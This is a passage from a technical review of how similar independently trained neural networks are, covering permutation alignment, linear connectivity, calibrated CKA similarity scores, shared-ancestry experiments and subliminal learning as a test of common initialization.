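Even if every pair of networks can be aligned, the whole set might not fit into one basin. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues call the claim about pairs weak linear connectivity and the claim about the whole set strong linear connectivity. With ten networks, which form 45 pairs, the weak claim allows a different reordering of neurons for each pair, while the strong claim requires one set of ten orderings, one per network, that works for all 45.

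Sharma and colleagues also point out that the formal version of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture is stronger still, and they know of no direct evidence for it. It requires a single reordered copy of one network to connect to every other network in the set, while the others keep their existing orders. The copy would also have to connect to its original, so a path with one bend, through the copy, would join any two networks in the set without further reordering.

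One test of strong connectivity is to train networks A, B and C independently, align A and B to C separately, and then measure the barrier between the reordered A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier shrank as the networks got wider. But it stayed much higher than when A and B were aligned directly, so matching both networks to C did not bring them into the same basin. Width alone may explain part of the decrease, since some very wide networks can be averaged with their neurons in any order.

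The result depends on the search method. The paper on weight matching and singular directions reports a similar test, in which the barrier between the two indirectly aligned networks was smaller with weight matching than with learned reorderings. This makes sense if weight matching aligns both networks to the same strong directions in the third, while a learned reordering only has to make one particular average perform well.

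### Aligning two whole training runs

Sharma and colleagues found evidence that a reordering of neurons that aligns two finished networks also largely aligns their earlier checkpoints. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, found one reordering that aligned the finished networks, and applied it to every earlier pair of checkpoints. The error barrier was between 3% and 8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without reordering. This is a large reduction, but the barrier still exceeds the 2% limit that Frankle and colleagues used for linear connectivity.

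The success early in training isn't trivial, because weight matching applied directly to the checkpoints failed until about epoch 80. A better order of the neurons already existed before then, but the algorithm couldn't find it. *Git Re-Basin* had reported that networks did not align early in training, and this result suggests that the search caused at least part of that failure.

Sharma and colleagues also copied each of the two networks partway through training and trained the copies on data in a new order. If the copies split off after about five epochs, when copies of one network stay linearly connected to each other, the reordering computed for the original pair also aligned the copies. Copies therefore inherit a neuron order stable enough for one reordering to align two entire families of networks.

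A pruning experiment gives evidence of shared structure that doesn't depend on averaging at all:

1. Prune network A in repeated rounds and record which weights remain.
2. Reorder independent network B to match A.
3. Reset B's weights to their values early in training, keep only the weights in the positions recorded from A, and retrain.

B matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 7% of its weights. When Sharma and colleagues used the same positions without reordering B's neurons, B did not reach that accuracy at any level of pruning. This control kept the same number of weights in every layer and changed only which neurons they belonged to. The positions that mattered in A therefore also mattered in B once B's neurons were reordered to match A's.

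### Averaging networks that have learned nothing

Reordering neurons can also make an average work when neither network has learned any features. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of fully connected networks, found the neuron order that best matched their activations, and then applied it to the random weights the networks had started from. The average of those random weights classified pictures of clothing well above chance. Averaging more than two initializations improved accuracy further.

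Benzing and colleagues conclude that the initializations already lie in the same loss valley. But the random weights contain no information about clothing, so any such information in the averaged network must come from the order chosen for the units. A layer of 2,048 units, like the ones they used, has so many possible orders that choosing one can encode nearly 20,000 bits. The search probably pairs units whose random weights happen to share a useful component, and averaging keeps that component while the rest partly cancels. In another experiment, they found equally good orders without training the networks, by using the training data to calculate which weight changes would lower the loss.

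This is a reason for caution with any alignment fitted to data, because some of the merged network's performance may come from the fitting. The effect is limited, though, since the averaged initializations performed above chance but were not a substitute for trained networks. Benzing and colleagues found no notable effect in the simple convolutional networks they tested, and Sharma and colleagues found that orders computed at initialization did not lower barriers after training in their larger networks.

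### Is there one common basin?

The evidence is strongest for pairs of wide image classifiers. *Git Re-Basin* verified connectivity between two models and discussed larger groups only briefly, as Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) point out in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some reordering connects any two independent networks | good for wide image classifiers, mixed for narrow ones |
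| One reordering aligns two whole training runs | good, although small barriers remain |
| One order per network connects all of them | limited to easy tasks and a trend with increasing width |
| After reordering, the loss is convex across the whole region of solutions | not established |

The last claim would not follow even if the third were true. Strong connectivity concerns the lines between trained networks. Unlike convexity, it doesn't guarantee low loss between points on different lines.

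A common basin also would not show that networks learn common features. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai found low loss, after rescaling the outputs, throughout the triangle whose corners are one VGG-11, a second, independently trained VGG-11 with its neurons reordered, and the sum of their weights. These networks share a basin by the usual definition, but the method works by keeping their computations separate and does not require them to have common features.

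### Why failure is harder to interpret

If the cross terms are substantial and the same search fails on unrelated networks, a successful alignment supports the claim that the aligned networks converged to the same features up to symmetry. Different features are only one of several possible explanations for a failed alignment.

A failed search may have missed a good order. Sharma and colleagues observed this early in training and also in pruned networks, where weight matching failed but the order found for the full networks worked. They therefore refuse to treat a failed search as evidence either way, which seems slightly too strict. If a search reliably recovers orders known to exist in similar networks, its failure on a new pair is some evidence, though not proof, that no good order exists.

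Reordering may also be the wrong transformation, as it is for transformers that store the same information along rotated directions and for the hand-built pair of networks in *Git Re-Basin*. Bürgin and colleagues also point to approximate symmetries, which change the weights in ways no reordering can undo but leave the function nearly the same on the inputs a network actually receives.

The networks may also be too narrow. Even if both draw on the same large set of features, a narrow layer has room for only some of them, so many units may have no close counterpart in the other network. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhan and colleagues found that once the layer is wide enough, the barrier after reordering shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. At that rate, halving the barrier takes a layer four times as wide.

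Benzing and colleagues found barriers in most of their experiments with convolutional networks, including wide ones, so width doesn't explain every failure. The barriers grew when they used learning rates close to the point where training breaks down, which they take as a sign that training finds different solutions at high learning rates. But their tests predate the REPAIR correction, so variance collapse may account for part of the barriers. Later work cited in the study of weight matching found that higher learning rates made alignment easier, so their effect is unsettled. Determining whether such networks learned different features requires comparing their activations directly.

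## How similar networks are when they share no weights

Independent networks have clearly similar activations, especially in the layers near the input. It is harder to say how much of this similarity they learned, because untrained networks also score high on the usual measures. Any two networks that roughly preserve which inputs look alike will resemble each other.

### Vision networks trained from different seeds

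Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and a different order of examples. For each layer, Kapoor and colleagues recorded both networks' activations on the same images, $X_A$ and $X_B$, with a row per unit. They then looked for the matrix $M$ that brings $MX_A$ closest to $X_B$ and reported the correlation between the two. They repeated this with three limits on $M$:

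- A permutation score allows $M$ only to reorder neurons.
- A Procrustes score also allows rotations and reflections.
- A linear regression score allows any matrix.

All the scores come from cross-validation, so a flexible $M$ could not score well just by fitting noise in one set of images.

Similarity was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth on all three measures. Rotations did almost as well as arbitrary matrices, so the two networks' activations have much the same geometry. Permutation scores were lower. To test how much these scores depend on individual neurons, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations before searching for the best order. The rotation makes each unit a random mixture of the original ones, which destroys any match between single neurons.

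| Network | Dataset | Permutation score, lowest to highest layer | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |

Rotation usually lowered the score, so neurons in separately trained networks correspond to some extent. But much of the score often remained, and that part can't come from matching neurons. It probably comes from a few shared directions that account for much of the variation in activations, since any two units that pick up those directions will correlate. The drop after rotation therefore indicates neuron-level convergence better than the score does. The drop varied widely. In one layer of ResNet-18 on ImageNet,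 the original score was apparently three times the rotated one, while in one layer of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, rotation slightly raised the score.

In vision transformers, rotation made no noticeable difference, as one would expect from the symmetries of transformers, whose residual stream is not tied to particular axes.

Similarity also depends on the test images. Kapoor and colleagues compared networks on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with inverted colours. The early layers of two ImageNet networks were about as similar as they were on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged, especially on pictures the networks classified badly. Two networks can therefore look more alike on familiar data than they are in general.

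### Most of the similarity appears in the first epoch

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the Procrustes score during training. Most of the eventual similarity appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy levelled off. The earliest convolutional layers were already similar in untrained networks, and training sometimes made them slightly less similar.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the inputs and the architecture drive most convergence, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. The timing alone doesn't establish this, because a network can learn a lot about the task from the 1.2 million labelled images in one epoch of ImageNet, and they did not measure when within that epoch the similarity arose. Their better evidence is a pair of ResNet-50s trained without any labels, which showed the same early rise in similarity and the same decline with depth.

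Linear connectivity takes much longer to appear than similar activations. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet had to share their first 18 epochs of training to be linearly connected. Copies that split after one epoch should already have similar activations, but averaging their weights still fails.

### Fifty language model runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same text collection, but each had its own starting weights and its own division of the text into batches. The runs were mostly consistent. Only two of the fifty stood out in accuracy, both 410-million-weight models whose loss had spiked during training.

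Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Even the 0.5 is partly due to easy questions, because two models agree whenever both answer correctly.

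The study also trained simple classifiers to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's activations. For runs of the same size, the classifiers did about equally well and improved at about the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but the results don't establish this, because each run had its own classifier and two runs could store the same information in quite different ways. The study also measured the angle between representations, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

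Kapoor and colleagues directly compared activations across seeds in Pythia models with 160 million weights. Similarity was high at every depth, without the decline seen in vision networks. It peaked after about 8 to 10 billion training tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly while the models kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

### Language models can improve while growing apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared what the PolyPythias models output. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

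$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero if the two agree exactly and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds, using five seeds per model size and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models do | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | give nearly equal probability to every token | hardly changes |
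| 16 to 256 | learn how common each token is | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | start using context | rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | get better at using long contexts | falls slowly in larger models |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models became less alike even though their loss kept falling. At step 256, they agreed because they all predicted overall word frequencies regardless of context. Once they began to use context, each did so differently. This probably also explains why their agreement on multiple-choice answers peaked so early.

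The later recovery was faster in larger models, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds were more similar on common words and on function words, such as articles and pronouns, than on nouns and verbs. On rare words, they ended up further apart than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the phases may partly reflect the learning rate, which was still rising during the most rapid changes.

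The rare words show why agreement needs a baseline. Untrained models agree quite well because none of them has learned anything. Training can only make their predictions more specific, so the predictions can differ in more ways.

### A shared pattern without a usable structure

Two networks can also share an obvious pattern without sharing the structure it seems to indicate. The clearest example is the LSTM whose number embeddings had a period-10 pattern, even though the last digit could not be read from them linearly.

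Fu and colleagues explain how this can happen. Group the $N=1{,}000$ numbers by their remainder after division by $T$, so that for $T=10$ each group has the same last digit. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of them all. The total strength of the pattern with period $T$ is then

$$\Phi_T=\frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

It depends only on how far apart the group averages are. To identify the last digit, a linear classifier also needs the numbers in each group to stay close together.

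Suppose a number's embedding is just its last digit plus $b$ times its remaining digits, so that 27 becomes $7+2b$. If $b=0.001$, every number ending in 7 has an embedding between 7 and 7.1, and the last digit is easy to read. If $b=1$, then 9, 18 and 27 all have the embedding 9, and the classifier can't separate them. The average embeddings for the ten last digits are the same distances apart in both cases, so the period-10 pattern is equally strong.

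Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million weights to see what produces the readable structure. Converting their chance-corrected scores to ordinary accuracy gives:

| Model | Numbers in the training text | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | unchanged | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | unchanged | 80% |
| LSTM | unchanged | about 10%, or chance |
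| Transformer | swapped with those of another passage | 36% |
| Transformer | drawn at random according to their overall frequency | about 10%, or chance |

All five models had the period-10 pattern. The pattern requires only that some numbers occur more often than others, so finding it in two models is weak evidence that they learned similar features. The readable structure is better evidence because it depends on the architecture and on the contexts in which numbers appear. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, was enough to produce this structure in the LSTM.

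The random seed can matter too. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. Under one common optimizer, the network from one seed eventually learned to add, while the network from the other never generalized beyond its training examples. With numbers of up to nine digits, which span several tokens, the runs converged on the same periodic structure. Unlike the single-token task, this one requires that structure, because each output token is a sum modulo 1,000.

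### How high unrelated activations score

Measured similarity can also be an artefact of the score. Suppose two layers of width $d$ produce completely random, unrelated activations on $n$ inputs. Taking the expected value of each part of the CKA formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Unrelated activations have a CKA score of about 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many dimensions as inputs. With that many dimensions, a random input resembles only itself, so both networks' tables of input similarities have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises the CKA score. The activations of real networks vary mostly along fewer directions, so the score expected by chance is lower, but not zero.

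Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wide models can therefore seem more alike than narrow ones. Deep models can also seem more alike than shallow ones, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models this way produces 144 scores, while comparing two 32-layer models produces 1,024.

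Their correction, null calibration, works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the two sets of activations.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, so that each input's activations in one model are paired with those of some other input in the other model. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling, typically 200 times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the scores don't exceed.
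4. Rescale the original score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, it must also take the highest score over all pairs for each shuffle, using the same shuffled order in every layer.

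### Which claims of convergence survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the claim by Huh and colleagues that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, then calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

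| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure counts how many of the ten inputs closest to each input in one model are also among the ten closest in the other. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their width, so calibration has little to correct.

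After calibration, the evidence still supports the claim that more capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but the evidence that their overall geometry converges is much weaker. Gröger and colleagues say that this convergence largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. The agreement about neighbours doesn't extend to distances, since a version of CKA sensitive only to small distances showed no similarity after calibration.

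These results don't overturn the findings about random seeds. Gröger and colleagues compared different kinds of model rather than separate runs of one model. Kapoor and colleagues' main comparisons between seeds are also less exposed to these problems because they used cross-validation and compared each layer only with its counterpart.

In calibration, a score above the shuffled ones does not show that either network has learned anything. Shuffling the inputs removes every connection between the two sets of activations, including the one that comes from giving both networks the same images. The original score will therefore exceed the shuffled ones whenever both networks preserve something about the input.

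### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two randomized networks from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet by adding different, very large random noise to every weight. On 20 images, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA similarity of 0.99. The pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with no noise added to either, scored only 0.95.

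Their correction compares the images' raw pixels too. Let $K$ be a network's table of how alike every pair of images looks, and $K_0$ the same table for the pixels. Cui and colleagues subtract the part of $K$ that $K_0$ can predict,

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple that leaves the smallest remainder. They then compute CKA from the two corrected tables. The score for the randomized pair fell to 0.43, while the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, so the order reversed.

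Cui and colleagues also compared the ImageNet network with 50 ResNet-18s trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, to see whether these pairs scored higher than pairs of randomized networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, at most 28% of the trained pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made, while all of them did with the corrected version. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that deep layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of picture. Their correction may also work less well in deep layers, since it removes only a linear effect of the pixels.

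*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the first layer of a trained ResNet can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training. A high first-layer score is therefore almost no evidence that two networks learned similar representations.

### Untrained language models score higher than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a similar effect in language models. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, and averaged the similarity over all 91 pairs. They then did the same with untrained, randomly initialized versions:

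| Models | CKA | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The CKA score for untrained models could be largely due to chance. One of the models, Mistral-7B, has layers with 4,096 dimensions, and with 800 inputs the formula for unrelated activations gives a CKA of 0.84. Usama and Chang did not apply null calibration. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap in the other column. The untrained models shared 59% of their five neighbours per problem, while unrelated models would share less than 1%.

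So untrained transformers represent the same problems as similar. This is probably because even a random transformer mixes together the tokens of a problem, so two problems with many words in common get similar activations. The 800 problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, which any such network could separate. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to architecture, but it would be more precise to say that the inputs are similar and the architecture preserves that similarity. Every model they tested was a transformer, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect is specific to that design.

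Raw CKA between trained language models is therefore poor evidence of learned convergence. Training could lower the score and still make some of the models more alike in important ways, because it may replace a crude similarity based on shared words with new features that only some of them have in common. For the same reason, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one wouldn't isolate what the models learned. In vision networks, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that training generally increased similarity beyond the earliest layers.

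The size of the gap is also uncertain. The same study also reports CKA scores between 0.83 and 0.94 in many comparisons of trained models, and it is unclear how these fit with the overall score of 0.612. If the higher figures are the right ones to compare, there is little or no gap. The models also differed in size, family and training data, so the score for trained models doesn't measure similarity across seeds.

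The models had higher CKA on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which also supports the view that high CKA need not reflect a shared solution. Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a calculation correctly.

### Near-zero scores for independent networks

Most of these scores are too high to accept without question. Neyshabur and colleagues' CKA scores for independent networks on chest X-rays are suspiciously low, with none above about 0.04.

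The scores were near zero even in the first convolution, where other researchers found high similarity between networks that had learned nothing, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the low scores. The X-rays don't explain them either, because Neyshabur and colleagues found scores below 0.01 in every layer on clip art and report a similar trend for photographs and quick drawings.

The networks were unusual in having no batch normalization, and they were large for a training set of 50,000 images. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found that in networks large relative to their training data, a single direction of variation, associated with a few dominant images, can determine the CKA between many layers. If different images dominated in each run, two networks could have very low CKA even if they represented most images similarly.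 But the paper doesn't address Neyshabur and colleagues' results, and it would be surprising to find this effect in the first convolution.

How Neyshabur and colleagues calculated their score may also matter. Before CKA, several studies had found little similarity between independent networks, which Kornblith and colleagues attributed to the measures used. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) confirmed that under canonical correlation analysis, an older measure, changing the random seed can make more difference than moving between distant layers of one network. Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA, but don't state which version, how many images they used, or how they handled the different positions within an image. Chance similarity can't explain their low score, because it raises scores.

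Their calculation may have depended on the order of the neurons. Only siblings share that order, so such a score would be moderate for siblings and near zero for independent networks at every depth, as in their results. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by shuffling one network's neurons and recomputing the score, because a correct CKA score would not change.

The cause remains unknown. Kapoor and colleagues' results make it unlikely that independent networks are generally so different, since even their permutation scores reached 0.72 or more in the most similar layers. But they did not compute CKA or use networks without batch normalization, so their results aren't a direct check.

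How important ancestry appears depends largely on which of these baselines is used. Judging by Neyshabur and colleagues' first-layer scores, almost all of the similarity between siblings looks inherited. None of the similarity looks inherited in Cui and colleagues' uncorrected comparison, where a network and its fine-tuned version scored lower than two randomized networks.

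## Experiments that vary ancestry

To measure the ancestry effect, an experiment has to change whether two networks share weights while keeping everything else the same. Neyshabur and colleagues' comparison came close, but their siblings had seen ImageNet and their independent networks had not. A fairer version would go like this:

1. Pretrain two networks, P and Q, with the same architecture and data but different random starts.
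2. Fine-tune two copies of P separately, giving the siblings P1 and P2. Fine-tune Q in the same way, giving Q1.
3. Compare the models at points where their accuracy is equal.
4. Measure the similarity of P1 and P2, and of P1 and Q1, on the same inputs.
5. Repeat the measurement on two untrained networks with different random starts.

P1 and Q1 share everything except weights, so the ancestry effect is how much more similar P1 and P2 are than P1 and Q1. Suppose the similarity score is 0.9 for the siblings, 0.7 for the independent pair and 0.5 for the untrained pair. Ancestry then adds 0.2, and the independent pair scores 0.2 above what its inputs and architecture produce without training. As with Usama and Chang's language models, subtracting the untrained score gives only a rough measure of convergence.

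Equal accuracy matters because more accurate networks agree more often regardless of ancestry. The untrained networks need different random starts because the untrained versions of P1 and P2 are the same network and would score 1. The experiment needs one more pair, pretrained separately from the same random weights, to show how much of the ancestry effect comes from the random start alone.

### Why public models cannot supply the comparison

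A survey of public models might give the same answer with less work. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and used developers' labels to link fine-tuned models to their parents. They counted 191,072 parent–child pairs and about 120 million pairs of siblings. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and a few lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

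The number of sibling pairs grows with the square of family size. A base model with 500 fine-tuned children produces 124,750 sibling pairs, but all of them depend on a single pretraining run. If that run produced an unusual feature, every pair may share it. For a question about ancestry, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of base models than to the number of pairs.

The same problem affects claims of convergence. If eight of the twelve models in a survey descend from one Llama checkpoint, their agreement is mostly one observation counted many times. Surveys tend to pick well-known models of one kind, which probably share a base much more often than models drawn at random from the whole site. Only about one in 14,000 random pairs is recorded as siblings.

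Choosing one model per family would avoid counting the same family repeatedly, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of ancestry. Related public models usually share an architecture, pretraining data and a tokenizer, while unrelated ones often differ in all three. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from the effects of these other differences.

The family records also omit any relationships that developers didn't log. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for these by giving 305 language models 600 prompts, converting the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and building a family tree from the distances between models. They found relationships that nobody had documented. But such a tree can't be used to test whether related models behave alike, because it groups models by how similarly they behave. It may also group a model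 with another that was trained on its outputs, even if the two never shared weights.

Laufer and colleagues report that siblings are more similar to each other than to their parent, but they measure "genetic similarity" by comparing text about the models, such as licences, languages and tasks, rather than weights or activations. Part of the pattern may come from the tags in that text, because siblings share a tag naming their parent and the parent has no such tag.

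### The same random start, with tasks in a different order

Controlled experiments avoid these problems, but "training history" means different things in different studies. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026), it means the order of the data. Each pair of small convolutional networks started from identical random weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

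Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 did so within 10,000 updates. Mutlu then measured how far their representations still differed, using a history score based on two layers:

$$H=1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

The score is 0 for representations that CKA treats as identical. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, which means an average CKA of about 0.86. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates, so further training on the same data did not make the networks' representations converge.

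The difference doesn't mean that one network had lost information about some of the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the networks' frozen activations, with 500 labelled examples per digit, the two histories gave practically the same accuracy. The effect also doesn't depend on learning different digits first. Five more pairs learned all ten digits in both phases, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and their matched networks scored 0.162.

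It is unclear how much of this is due to the reversed order, because the study has no pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that such pairs could also end up with different representations. If they also scored 0.139, reversing the tasks would have no effect beyond that of ordinary shuffling.

Mutlu's result also can't show how much similarity the shared random start preserved, because the study didn't measure untrained networks or networks with different starts. An average CKA of 0.86 could be high or ordinary for this task. Chance similarity from layer width is a smaller concern, because unrelated random activations would score only about 0.03 to 0.06 with 2,000 test images and layers of 64 and 128 dimensions.

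Despite their shared start, the two networks in each pair seem to have made mostly different mistakes. After 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.4% and 1.5%, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7% of images. If these figures refer to the same images, the two networks hardly ever gave the same wrong answer.

### Traces of a forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after international adoption. Each model began the second language with all the weights it inherited from the first. An adopted model therefore differs from a model trained on one language in two ways: it starts the new language from a trained checkpoint, and its training data includes a language that may be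 absent from the other model's.

In the main example, a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. It soon lost its ability to predict German text. With its original German decoder, it predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the decoder received shuffled input. Its accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, close to the 93.7% of a model trained only on French.

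Plantinga and colleagues looked for traces of German by running 500 German recordings through each model and comparing the models layer by layer. Their measure is like CKA, except that it uses only the rank order of the similarities between recordings. For reference, they also compared models with different random starts, both in pairs trained on the same language and in pairs trained on different languages.

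These reference points make the results easier to interpret than Mutlu's. In the first four of twelve layers, the adopted model's similarity to German-only models settled 8.3% of the way from the lower reference point to the upper one. In later layers, almost none of this extra similarity remained. The adopted model became nearly as similar to French-only models as two French-only models are to each other. By this measure, long training on the same language nearly outweighed the effect of the inherited weights.

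Much of the trace wasn't specific to German. A model that learned English before French also resembled the German-only models more than expected, by 6.3%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace roughly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 updates of first-language training, then levelled off and began to shrink with further training.

Relearning provides the stronger evidence. The adopted model reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than a French-only model, and in 12.8% fewer than the model that learned English first. General experience with another language therefore explains little of the advantage.

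Plantinga and colleagues also exchanged groups of layers between adopted and French-only models, retrained the connections briefly on French, and timed the relearning again. The advantage shrank most when they exchanged the first four layers. This supports the view that the benefit comes from the inherited early weights, and that a network can retain something useful from an ancestor even when this isn't visible in its ordinary performance.

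### Subliminal learning as a test of ancestry

Another test for common ancestry is whether one network can learn a trait from another's seemingly irrelevant outputs. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A developer gives a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and has it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers acquires the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. The figure was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and 91.1% for a student whose teacher had it.

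Training on the numbers can transfer this preference only if the teacher and student connect numbers and cats in compatible ways. Two copies of one checkpoint inherit the same connections, while independent networks would have to acquire them separately.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a simpler version with handwritten digits, which Li and colleagues repeated. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student trains only on images of random noise, without labels, and learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs.

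| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same random start as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different random start | 9.5% |
| Same random start, no training | 8.4% |
| Same random start, only the ghost output layer trained | 8.4% |
| Same random start, only the shared hidden layer trained | 73.1% |

The student learns to recognize digits only if it starts from the same random weights as the teacher. The last two rows show that the learning happens in the hidden layer, which feeds both sets of outputs. Averaging usually requires a shared trained checkpoint, but this transfer works when the networks share only their initial random weights.

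### Why a shared start helps

The theoretical argument considers small changes to the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\tau$ the change that training makes to the teacher. If $J$ contains the gradients of the ghost outputs at $\theta_0$, the teacher's ghost outputs differ from the student's by about $J\tau$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

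$$\Delta\theta=\eta J^{\top}J\tau .$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\tau\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\lVert J\tau\rVert^2\ge0 .$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, and it moves partly in that direction unless $J\tau$ is zero. If the teacher took one gradient step on the digits, $\tau$ points in the direction that lowers the digit loss fastest. To first order, training the student to match the ghost outputs then can't raise its digit loss and usually lowers it.

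In practice, both networks take many steps. Li and colleagues argue that the helpful part of each step accumulates while the rest averages out. In their experiment, the student's steps were noisy but consistently pointed partly in the right direction. The steps of a student with a different initialization showed almost no such tendency.

A student initialized differently from the teacher has different gradients, $J'$. The useful part of its update becomes $J'^{\top}J\tau$, whose overlap with $\tau$ can be positive, negative or zero. Most of the initial difference between the two networks' ghost outputs also comes from their unrelated random weights rather than from what the teacher learned.

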